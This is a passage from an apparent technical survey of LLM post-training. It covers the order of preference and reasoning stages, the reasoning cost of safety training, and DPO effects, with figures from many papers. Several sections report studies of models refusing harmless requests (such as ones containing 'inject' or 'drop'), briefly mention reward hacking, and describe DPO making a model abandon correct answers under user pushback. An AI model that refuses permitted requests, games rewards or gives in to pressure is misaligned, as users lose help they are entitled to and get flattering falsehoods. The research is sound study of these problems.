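Larger cuts in reasoning length do lower accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a medium-effort mode that uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens than the regular mode and loses around 9% in accuracy. NVIDIA trained this mode with length-adjusted rewards on mathematics, science and code, so preference training did not cause the loss, but a preference stage that shortened reasoning on hard problems could have a similar effect. Qwen's stage-by-stage results do not include reasoning length, so they cannot show whether shorter reasoning contributed to its losses.

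### Less varied answers

Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on answers that score well. If a preference stage similarly narrowed the range of approaches a model takes to a problem, the model might lose unusual ones that occasionally succeed.

Pass@1, the average success rate over single attempts, can stay the same even when a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in half its attempts, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Its pass@1 is 50% before and after training, but its pass@64, the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts, falls from almost 100% to 50%.

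In the Qwen team's experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 12.6 points but left pass@64 at 90.0%, while distillation raised pass@64 to 93.3%. Reinforcement learning here made the model more reliable without expanding the set of problems it could solve. The experiment provides no evidence that preference training removes useful approaches, because that set did not shrink and the rewards were verifiable rather than based on human preferences. Narrower sampling alone also would not explain why Qwen3's average AIME score fell, since concentrating on good answers raises that average.

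### A KL penalty towards an older model

A KL penalty helps preserve reasoning skills if its reference is the model that has just completed the reasoning stage. If the reference is an earlier fine-tuned model, the penalty instead pulls the model back towards its behaviour before that stage.

Suppose a model solved a certain problem 20% of the time after fine-tuning and 80% of the time after the reasoning stage. Counting only whether its answers are right or wrong, its KL divergence from the older version is

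$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}\approx 0.83$$

The penalty starts at this value or higher with the older reference, and unlearning could reduce it. With the newer reference, the penalty starts at zero and unlearning would raise it.

Recent developers use a very weak penalty, as in Nemotron 3 Super, or none at all. NVIDIA's guide to training Nemotron 3 Nano names the old fine-tuned model as the reference but sets the penalty's weight to zero, so the penalty has no effect. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. The penalty could in theory weaken reasoning, but none of these reports links a loss of reasoning to it.

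Math scores can even rise during preference training. The same guide to Nano describes a round of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. This round was meant to stop the model from making up tool calls. The rate of these errors fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 80.9% to 84.6%. The preferences concerned only one fault, so the result may not apply to training on general human preferences.

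### Where developers now put preferences

Nemotron 3 Super, from early 2026, trains on preferences in the last of its three stages. The first stage uses 21 training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring method, covering areas such as mathematics, code, safety, long documents and chat. In the second, the model fixes real software problems in isolated copies of code repositories, and tests determine whether the fixes work. NVIDIA separated this stage because the attempts take much longer and need longer contexts.

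Even this order is not entirely strict, because NVIDIA also used its preference judge throughout the first stage. In the last stage, NVIDIA used one-third of the first stage's learning rate. A lower rate makes each update smaller, which should limit forgetting, but NVIDIA reports only the finished model's scores, which don't show whether the lower rate had this effect.

Chang and colleagues give a more explicit reason for putting preferences last in Rufus-Air. They order the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward, so that the least reliable reward has the least time to do damage. Instruction following comes early, even though an AI judge scores it, because the model already does it fairly well and the team saw no serious reward hacking there.

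Other open models from the second half of 2026 use different orders. In October, NVIDIA described three:

- **Nemotron 3.5 Super** trains on verifiable and preference rewards together. Copies of the model then specialize in areas such as reasoning, tool use and chat, and one model learns from all of them.
- **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning**, a smaller model, has only verifiable rewards after fine-tuning.
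- **Nemotron 3.5 Bolt** trains on preferences first and then on tasks with tools, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026).

In June, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) had already moved beyond using only consecutive stages. Learning from specialists still needs careful timing, however. Nemotron 3.5 Super's scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, so the team split this training into two parts. The first part lasted 30 steps and gave 60% of its prompts to the reasoning and tool-use specialists and 20% to the chat specialist.

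The second part lasted 40 steps and focused on chat and vision, which had improved more slowly. A frozen copy of the model from the end of the first part took over the reasoning and tool-use prompts to keep those skills from drifting. Preferences thus still had a large role at the end, but with a safeguard not reported for Qwen3's general stage.

These examples come from only two companies, NVIDIA and Amazon, so they do not show that all recent open models follow the same order. A preference stage is also not always necessary. *What Broke & Why*, from November 2026, places it before the main reinforcement learning and notes that developers often skip it for models meant for checkable reasoning and tool use.

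## What does safety training cost a reasoning model?

Safety training can leave a model's reasoning ability almost unchanged or reduce it by more than reasoning training had added, depending on the method. Training the model to imitate short, fixed refusals does the most damage. Reinforcement learning or better-matched examples can preserve most of the model's reasoning scores, but it may still start refusing harmless requests.

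### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave the loss of reasoning its name. The Georgia Tech team took three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, which other teams had built by fine-tuning the same Qwen assistant on worked solutions. It then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 refusals of harmful requests, using one of two datasets:

- In DirectRefusal, the reasoning text is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal.
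- In SafeChain, the reasoning text considers at length why someone might ask and what harm could follow, and then the answer refuses.

To measure harmfulness, the team gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and had another model judge the answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B, the main model, in percent. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
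|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the model's accuracy by 22.6 points but more than tripled its rate of harmful answers. Training it on DirectRefusal for ten minutes on eight GPUs almost eliminated those answers, but left it less accurate than the original assistant. Training on SafeChain instead lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original assistant.

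The other two models lost about 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, a model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs lost only 1 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The third model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so a model can lose reasoning ability without becoming safer.

The harmfulness measure is also crude. In one example, someone asks what the "f word" is in Spanish, and the judge labels the correct answer hate speech and offensive language. Some of the measured improvement may come from the model refusing questions that many people would consider acceptable.

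Both stages in these experiments train the model to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning. The refusal datasets contain no mathematics or ordinary requests, so the safety stage does nothing to maintain those skills. DeepSeek-R1's last stage, by contrast, combined a safety reward model with rewards for correct answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning, so their figures are not estimates of how much a preference stage reduces reasoning ability.

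### Why reasoning models are often less safe

Imitating worked solutions also seems to explain much of the safety lost during reasoning training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models fine-tuned on such solutions with models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Averaged over five sets of harmful prompts, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by 24.8 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2.

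Some models became less safe even though that average fell. On the largest set, 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. The rate was 15.7% after reinforcement learning on mathematics and 50.3% for s1.1-32B. Four of the six models trained with verifiable rewards became more harmful on this set, three of them only slightly. The average fell because of the other two, which were trained from a mathematics model that had started at 62.6%. Verifiable rewards therefore sometimes made models less safe, but did much less damage than imitation.

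Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is to reweight the ways of answering that the model already had:

$$p^*(r\mid x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is one way of answering prompt $x$, and $g(r)$ is its chance of being correct. Suppose 90% of the correct approaches and 90% of the incorrect ones are safe. Shifting probability towards the correct approaches then leaves the share of safe answers at 90%. However, the theory considers each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training it on mathematics can change how it responds to a harmful request.

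Reasoning before answering can also make a model less safe, even without further training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

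The same team tested OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from each training stage. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests, the final reasoning model to 7.6% and the final ordinary assistant to 3.9%. Direct preference optimization raised the unsafe rate for both the reasoning model and the assistant, so training on preferences doesn't always make a model safer. Latif and colleagues warn that these two models were trained with different data and objectives, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap between them.

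Reasoning models can still be very safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks 32 open models by safety, and the top three are all reasoning models.

### How the form of the examples changes the cost

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that examples with more reasoning than DirectRefusal's can damage a model almost as much. DirectRefusal's damage may therefore not come only from teaching a model to stop thinking. The researchers propose that the damage depends on how much the examples differ from the model's own writing. To test this, they had the model rewrite each example in its own words and then trained it on the rewritten version.

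The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks before safety training. Afterwards it scored:

| Safety examples | Reasoning in the examples | Trained on the originals | Trained on the rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | One fixed sentence | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | A fixed three-step assessment | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | Longer reasoning based on safety policies | 40.7% | 44.1% |

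Rewriting reduced the DirectRefusal loss from 39.3 points to 9.1, while the average safety score stayed above 96%. The same idea may explain why DeepSeek's model lost so little from training on SafeChain, since another model trained on R1's outputs wrote the SafeChain examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) likewise has the model generate its own safety examples.

In one experiment, Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters on the rewritten examples, and the average loss in reasoning disappeared. Safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and the reasoning average was 59.2%, slightly above where it began. Training the same parameters on the original examples had no effect on safety, so examples in the model's own words may work with much smaller changes to the model.

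Using fewer safety examples should also limit the loss of reasoning ability. In one test, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples grew from 100 to 600. In a separate test, ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety score to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for 1,000 examples.

### Reinforcement learning instead of imitation

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) trained two models by reinforcement learning on the prompts from STAR-1. An open reward model trained on preferences scored the responses, so this tests a preference stage more closely than *Safety Tax* does. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

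| Model | Training | AIR-Bench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 26 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| | Imitation of STAR-1 | 59 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 66 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 40 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| | Imitation of STAR-1 | 51 | 59.8 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 58 | 58.3 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

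Reinforcement learning removed the measured loss in reasoning ability on the 7-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-8B's GPQA score fell by 1.2 points, or about two questions out of 198, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance.

But imitating STAR-1 reduced reasoning performance very little here too. Imitating another dataset, R2D-R1, lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score by 14.2 points. For reasoning, the choice of examples to imitate mattered more than the choice between imitating good examples and using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage on safety.

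Jia and colleagues suggest that imitation training makes a model explore fewer approaches. In solutions to AIME problems, the model's average uncertainty about the token following words such as "wait" and "hmm" fell from 3.12 bits to 2.73 after imitation training, and to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Yet the imitation-trained model scored slightly higher on AIME than the original, so the lower uncertainty did not visibly weaken its mathematics.

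Reinforcement learning can also reduce accuracy while barely improving safety. Latif and colleagues used GRPO with an AI judge to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. Its unsafe rate only fell from 15.4% to 15.2%, while its accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. They also tried a second method, which tested random changes to the parameters, combined those that scored well and pulled the model back towards its starting point. This reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9% and left accuracy at 92.5%. However, they trained each version only once and used different data for the two methods, so the difference may not be due to GRPO itself.

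### Protecting reasoning at every update

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as

$$\mathcal{T}_r=\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_r$ is average performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ is the model afterwards. A fall from 65% to 60% is a tax of 5 points, and any improvement is a tax of zero.

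Their method first fine-tunes the model on 100 refusals with reasoning, then applies GRPO to a mixture of harmful prompts and reasoning problems. Four rewards measure whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. GPT-4o assigns the scores, so although the team calls these rewards verifiable, they are closer to the rubric rewards of a preference stage than to a check run by a program.

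The method also changes any safety update that would harm reasoning. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients for safety and reasoning, which give the directions in which the parameters should move to improve each. If the two conflict, their inner product is negative, and the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_s^{\text{new}}=g_s-(g_s\cdot u)\,u,\qquad u=g_r/\|g_r\|$$

Here $u$ is the reasoning gradient scaled to a length of 1. For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-1,2)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(0,2)$, which still improves safety but no longer opposes the reasoning gradient.

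| Size of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Average on five benchmarks | Largest fall on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 → 47.4 | MATH-500, 79.8 → 77.8 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | LiveCodeBench, 39.8 → 33.7 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 → 73.8 | MMLU (general knowledge), 67.7 → 64.6 |

Averaged across benchmarks, the tax is zero for two models and 0.7 points for the third. But in an average, gains on one benchmark can offset losses on another, and every model scored lower on at least one benchmark. Sun and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that the method effectively eliminates the tax.

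The mathematical guarantee is also narrower, covering only the immediate effect of a small update on the reasoning problems used in training, and it only limits the remaining error. It doesn't cover the initial fine-tuning, after which the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score had already fallen to 34.9%. The test used only 166 problems, so the full 6-point drop could be chance, though all seven safety-trained versions in the comparison scored below the original.

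Removing the gradient correction lowered MATH-500 from 93.1% to 90.6% and LiveCodeBench from 33.7% to 32.5%. The correction seems to help, but modestly.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that has learned to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" may also refuse "How do I blow up a balloon?" Mathematics benchmarks can't detect this problem because their questions don't resemble dangerous requests, but XSTest includes harmless questions that do. Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B answered all of these questions before safety training and only 49.8% after training with DirectRefusal. Training on only ten examples lowered the rate to 51.8%.

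Sun and colleagues measured needless refusals on three benchmarks and safety on two, using versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, without harmless prompts in training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, with harmless prompts in training | 22.3% | 96.1% |

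The main safety results for their 7-billion-parameter model match those of the version that refuses almost half of these harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts, with rewards for recognizing and answering them, lowered safety by 3 points and cut needless refusals by more than half, though the rate was still almost five times the original. Jia and colleagues did not test for needless refusal, so their results don't show how much reinforcement learning affected it. DeepSeek-R1's lower score on Chinese SimpleQA after its last stage may also reflect needless refusal.

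One reason safety-trained models refuse harmless requests is that harmless words in dangerous training prompts become triggers for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples "inject", "drop" and "execute", all ordinary terms in database programming. Its remedy is to extract these triggers from the harmful prompts and build harmless training examples around them.

Stock refusal sentences make the problem worse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on refusals that either began with a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" or only explained the danger. Leaving out the stock sentence raised the share of harmless XSTest questions the model answered from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Llama is not a reasoning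 model, but DirectRefusal uses similar stock sentences in both its reasoning text and its answers.

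## Is it better to train on preferences first?

Training on preferences first can improve a model's reasoning as well as its conversation, but the published evidence doesn't show that this order is best. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade gained more on a coding benchmark from its initial preference stage than from its later code stage. Its developers had initially tried training on mathematics and code before preferences, but they published no scores from that attempt. Three months later, they moved preference training to the middle of the sequence for their next model.

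### Nemotron-Cascade stage by stage

Wang and colleagues published scores for three models after every stage of training. The model in the table below has 8 billion parameters and can either reason at length or answer at once, depending on a flag in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it was trained on preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs from public code repositories.

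| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | Preferences | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.6 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

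The 20-point rise on Arena-Hard after preference training is expected, since both the benchmark and the reward favour answers that a judge rates highly. The 11-point rise on LiveCodeBench is more surprising, because the team had removed mathematics and competitive programming from the preference prompts. The code stage itself added only 4.7 points. The other two models, which always reason before answering, gained 10.7 and 9.1 points on LiveCodeBench from preference training.

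The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 20.7 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between their preference prompts and IFEval's, and to a conflict between the two kinds of reward. A reward model may score a full, well-rounded summary higher even if it exceeds the requested 300 words. The checker in the instruction stage gives full marks to any summary under 300 words, even a bad one.

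In early experiments, training on the instruction-following checker alone lowered Arena-Hard scores. The team limited the drop in this model to 2.1 points by training instruction following only in the mode that answers without reasoning first. For the two models that always reason, the team added the preference score to the checker's reward.

The mathematics stage then raised the AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points, and the last two stages mainly improved the skills they trained. The software-engineering reward was not strictly verifiable, because the team avoided running tests for every attempt by having another language model estimate how closely a proposed fix matched the human one.

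### Why preference training helped with code

Wang and colleagues attribute this to preference training reducing repetition and verbosity, so the model finished more of its solutions within the length limit. The limit was 64,000 tokens in the tests but only 12,000 during preference training, where unfinished answers usually scored badly. They had found that small and medium-sized models often wrote too much after fine-tuning, leaving 15–20% of their AIME solutions unfinished at 32,000 tokens.

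A model can score much higher by finishing more of its attempts, even if its reasoning doesn't improve. Suppose a model finishes 80% of its attempts and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 60%. If it learns to finish 95% and still gets 75% of those right, it scores 71%.

The length of the model's reasoning on LiveCodeBench fits this account. It fell sharply during preference training, while accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. The instruction stage shortened the reasoning by another 20% and lowered accuracy by only half a point. The mathematics and code stages then made the reasoning longer again, and this time accuracy improved on the harder problems.

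But the team doesn't report how many LiveCodeBench solutions were unfinished before and after the preference stage, or give scores with a higher limit. If the explanation is right, a higher limit should shrink the gain.

Mathematics training can also remove some of the excess. The mathematics stage began with a limit of 24,000 tokens, and models typically failed to finish 30–50% of their solutions to the training problems within it. After about 100 steps, that share fell to around 15%. A pipeline that started with mathematics might therefore have gained some of the same efficiency.

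### Do later stages erase earlier ones?

Training on preferences first helps only if the model keeps what it learned from them. Wang and colleagues give four reasons why a sequence of reinforcement-learning stages should cause little forgetting.

Reinforcement learning may preserve earlier skills better than fine-tuning partly because the model trains on its own answers. In fine-tuning, the model stops seeing examples from an earlier subject when the next dataset begins. In reinforcement learning, old habits keep appearing in the model's answers, and training continues to reward those that still help. This should protect a habit such as checking one's work, which is useful in both mathematics and code. It protects skills less if the new prompts never require them, such as writing a tactful letter.

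They also argue that reinforcement learning doesn't force the model to reproduce particular tokens. Many different answers can earn the reward, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its existing style. However, a reward that doesn't measure a quality does nothing to preserve it, as the badly written 300-word summary shows.

Wang and colleagues' third argument is that the rewards largely agree, because accurate and concise answers do well in most subjects. They expect forgetting where two rewards conflict sharply and the prompts are similar. The large fall in IFEval is an example of this, so it supports their account of when forgetting happens but also shows that their pipeline did not avoid it.

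Finally, they kept the prompts of different stages as distinct as possible and moved from general subjects to specialized ones, so that general habits would not overwrite specialized skills. A pipeline that chose its prompts or order differently would not have this protection.

The model retained most of its gains. Its scores fell by 2.2 points on Arena-Hard, 1.8 on AIME 2025 and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench between the end of the stage that trained each skill and the end of the pipeline. The AIME loss is small enough to be chance variation between attempts. The experiment cannot show which of the four reasons kept the losses small.

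Reinforcement learning can do much more damage to skills outside its training domain. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used GRPO to train a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. Training on a general set of mathematics problems lowered its average on two coding benchmarks from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training instead on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, lowered the average to 29.6%. The same Countdown training lowered the fine-tuned assistant version's average by only 2.3 points.

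Some of these losses may come from the format of the answers. After training on the general problems, the pretrained model gained 12 points on one coding benchmark and lost 26 on the other, whereas a real loss of coding skill would probably have lowered both. Nemotron-Cascade had learned from about 2.8 million worked coding solutions before its reinforcement learning began, which may also have helped it keep its coding skill. Even so, training a model on its own answers clearly does not always prevent forgetting.

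### The comparison that is missing

Wang and colleagues originally trained on mathematics and code before preferences and instructions. They moved preference training ahead of mathematics after finding that a model trained on preferences starts the mathematics stage with better scores and needs far fewer steps. They also tried putting instruction following before preferences, and describe the results as much worse.

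A fair test would train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one in each order, with the same data and number of steps for each stage, and compare the results. NVIDIA's report contains no such comparison and no scores for either rejected order. NVIDIA also changed the order during development, when other parts of the training may have changed too.

The team observed that the same mathematics training brought five different 8-billion-parameter checkpoints to about 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. This suggests that training on preferences first may mainly shorten the mathematics training rather than raise the final score. The team doesn't say how many of the five had already trained on preferences, so this is a guess.

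### Nemotron-Cascade 2 changes the order

In March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* described a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. It trained in this order:

1. Instruction following
2. Science questions, tool use and structured output together
3. Distillation from the best earlier versions of the model
4. Preferences
5. Long documents
6. Code
7. Software engineering

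The team still trains on preferences before code, but it now trains on instruction following before preferences, an order that had given much worse results three months earlier. The team chose this order because instruction training lowers Arena-Hard scores, while the new preference stage hardly affects instruction following. The model can learn to follow instructions as well as possible first, then recover its conversational quality. Early instruction training also produces a good teacher for the distillation step.

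Several changes could explain why preference training no longer harmed instruction following. The new judge reasons before it scores, and Wang and colleagues had predicted that such a judge would handle strict instructions better. The stage lasted about 30 steps instead of 800 and used a KL penalty. The team also trained only in the reasoning mode. Splitting each batch between the two modes had worked best for the first model, but in the second it harmed instruction following so much that later stages could not fully repair it.

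This reversal supports the team's broader conclusion that the best order is "not a universal constant" but depends on how a particular model behaves after fine-tuning and how its training tasks affect each other. The team's rule is to choose the order that causes the least interference between subjects while giving priority to the most important ones. The team also acknowledges that a good order reduces forgetting without eliminating it, and that the losses become more noticeable as more tasks are added. The report does not compare finished models trained in different orders.

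Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of the same idea in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. The Microsoft team used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and six negotiation tasks, including haggling over a price, agreeing a job contract and scheduling a meeting. They scored each outcome from 0 to 1. They first trained a separate model on each task and tested it on all six. Training on scheduling, for instance, lowered the haggling score from 0.32 to 0.17 and the job-contract score from 0.48 to 0.31.

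They used these results to design an order that put scheduling first, before the model had learned much that scheduling training could damage. Job contracts came last, because training on other tasks easily eroded that skill. They compared this order with a random one and with one designed to be bad, using the same starting model and limit of 200 steps per stage.

| Order | Average score on the six tasks |
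|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.46 |
| Designed to limit interference | 0.63 |
| Random | 0.58 |
| Designed to be bad | 0.56 |

The best order produced about 60% more improvement than the worst. Later stages sometimes improved an earlier skill. For example, the scheduling score rose from 0.62 after the scheduling stage to 0.76 after two later stages on dividing up goods.

Hua and colleagues trained only one model in each order, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Their rewards also came from the outcomes of negotiations rather than from a model of human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that order can matter a great deal, but not whether preferences should come before reasoning.

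### Learning preferences from fixed pairs

The Allen Institute for AI also trains two families of open models, Tülu and OLMo, on preferences before verifiable rewards. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, so the model generates no answers during this stage.

DPO treats the model's own probabilities as a reward. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, write the reward of an answer as

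$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before this stage and $\beta$ controls the strength of the update. An answer has a positive reward if it has become more likely since the stage began. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}}$$

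At the start both rewards are zero, so the predicted chance of preferring $y^+$ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted chance rises only to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

According to Blank and colleagues, a GPT model selected the preference pairs for Tülu 3 by judging answers from a pool of models. OLMo 2 went through the same sequence of stages, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports consistent gains from verifiable rewards at both sizes tested.

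The reasoning version of OLMo 3 was trained on a different kind of preference pair. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took every preferred answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, without comparing the individual answers. The pairs therefore reflect the difference between a strong and a weak reasoner more than they reflect human preferences. More fine-tuning on the strong model's answers alone had made OLMo 3 worse, but training it to prefer those answers to the weak model's made it better.

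In the final stage, a judge also scored responses to general conversation prompts, which made up about a fifth of all prompts. The first release of the 32-billion-parameter model stopped after 750 steps of this stage, and OLMo 3.1 continued to 2,300.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
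| LiveCodeBench v3 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

As in Nemotron-Cascade, the early stage improved mathematics and code but weakened instruction following, which training with verifiable rewards then restored. But the longer final stage erased the 9.5-point gain on AlpacaEval, even though it rewarded good conversation on some prompts. The team did not use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its DPO version. The 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score rose from 43.9 to 50.6 with DPO and then to 52.1 with reinforcement learning, so the loss is not inevitable.

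Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. This supports including DPO, but it doesn't settle the order, because they did not try DPO after reinforcement learning. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model Apertus 1.5 was trained in that order, with a final alignment stage after DPO.

Training on preferences first can also introduce faults that later training on verifiable rewards doesn't fix. Blank and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 assistant 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning, 32% after preference training with DPO, and still about 32% after training on verifiable rewards.

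The choice of preference pairs caused much of this increase. The pairs came from two Qwen3 models, and the large one gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate after DPO was only 0.6%. In Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, DPO on the original pairs slightly lowered the rate, but DPO on the Qwen3 pairs more than doubled it.

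## Can both rewards be trained at the same time?

Developers can train a model on both rewards at once, as the South Korean company NAVER did to protect its model's reasoning. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) reports that reasoning got slightly worse when preference training followed the reasoning stage, much as in Qwen3, so NAVER put both checkable problems and preference prompts into every batch.

The team reports that joint training kept the gains from both rewards and made the pipeline simpler. But it gives no scores for the two approaches in either the training or the evaluation section, so readers can't tell how large the original loss was or how much of it mixing prevented.

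Mixing the two rewards should help because the checker keeps testing the model's reasoning during preference training. If preference updates make the model worse at algebra, it starts to fail problems it used to solve, and the next updates can correct this, whereas a separate preference stage has no checker reward to correct it.

The loss may also have come from a KL penalty that pulled the model toward an old reference model. NAVER's preference training used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, a hundred times R1's, and the reference was the fine-tuned model from before the reasoning stage. If the sequential run used the same penalty, a newer reference model might have worked as well as mixing.

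### DeepSeek-V3.2's single stage

DeepSeek-R1's last stage mixed the two rewards for only 400 steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a later model that learned reasoning, tool use and human preferences together in a single stage lasting thousands of steps. DeepSeek says this balances performance across subjects and avoids the forgetting that is common when stages follow one another, but it doesn't support these claims with a comparison against separate stages.

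The model could already reason well when the stage began. DeepSeek had trained specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search, and others for writing and general questions. It then fine-tuned the final model on examples the specialists generated. This brought the model to just below the specialists' level, and reinforcement learning closed the gap. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that R1 could use preference rewards only once earlier stages had made its reasoning solid. V3.2 is consistent with this, since it too could reason before its mixed stage.

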